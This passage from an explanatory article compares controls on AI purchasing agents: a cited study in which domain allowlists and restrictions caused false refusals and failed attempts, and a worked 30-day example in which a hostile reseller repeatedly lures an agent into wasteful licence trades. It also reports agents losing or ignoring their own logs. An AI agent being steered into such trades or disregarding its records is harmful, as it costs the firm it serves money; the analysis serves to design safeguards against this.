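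The restrictions made seven tasks impossible. On the other 82, the success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Agents rarely gave up early, instead trying until time ran out or finishing with a wrong solution, so a false refusal can lead to a long series of failed attempts as well as a failed task. In one task that Davidovich and colleagues ran 100 times under each condition, the success rate stayed at about 84% but the median cost nearly tripled.

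The study's standard solutions used 30 internet domains, and the allowlist omitted 21 of them. Yet the allowlist alone made only one task impossible, because the agents could get equivalent material from listed domains. A purchasing agent may likewise find a substitute among its approved suppliers, at least for common goods, though it could pay more or spend longer looking.

### The controls in one month of trading

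The licence example needs a set of honest trades before the controls can be compared. Suppose that over 30 days the agent should make these 62 trades, asking once for each:

- 30 purchases of market data, one each afternoon, at $40 each
- 30 licence changes for new employees at half past nine one morning, at $0.50 each
- one $10 purchase from a supplier that isn't on the allowlist
- one return to an earlier licence that works better, with a $5 restocking fee, at half past three one afternoon

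The last two fall on days without the licence changes. When the reseller is active, it makes its first offer at midnight and another every 3.6 minutes. The spending cap resets at midnight, and the no-reversal rule has a separate ledger for each employee's licence.

| Control | Loss in 30 days | Honest trades refused without the reseller | Honest trades refused with the reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
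| No control | $6,000 | 0 | 0 |
| $60 daily cap | $1,800 | 0 | 62 |
| Token bucket for licence changes (10 tokens, one more an hour) | $365 | 20 | 31 |
| Allowlist without the reseller | $0 | 1 | 1 |
| No-reversal rule | $1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reliable memory | $1 | 0 | 0 |
| Memory wiped daily | $30 | 0 | 0 |

The cap looks harmless until the reseller starts using it up by 7:12 each morning. If the firm loses 20 cents on every dollar of honest spending refused, the refusals add $246 to the cap's $1,800 loss but only $4 to the bucket's $365 loss.

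The figures in the table are calculated from the rules, not measured in the licence example, and experiments support some of them better than others. Software has kept agents within spending caps and recipient allowlists in repeated tests, so those limits should hold if every payment is checked against them. No published test appears to have applied a no-reversal rule to AI agents. The two memory rows are best cases. They assume that an agent reads its log correctly, acts on it and recognises an honest exception, but agents in experiments often lost or ignored what they had recorded.
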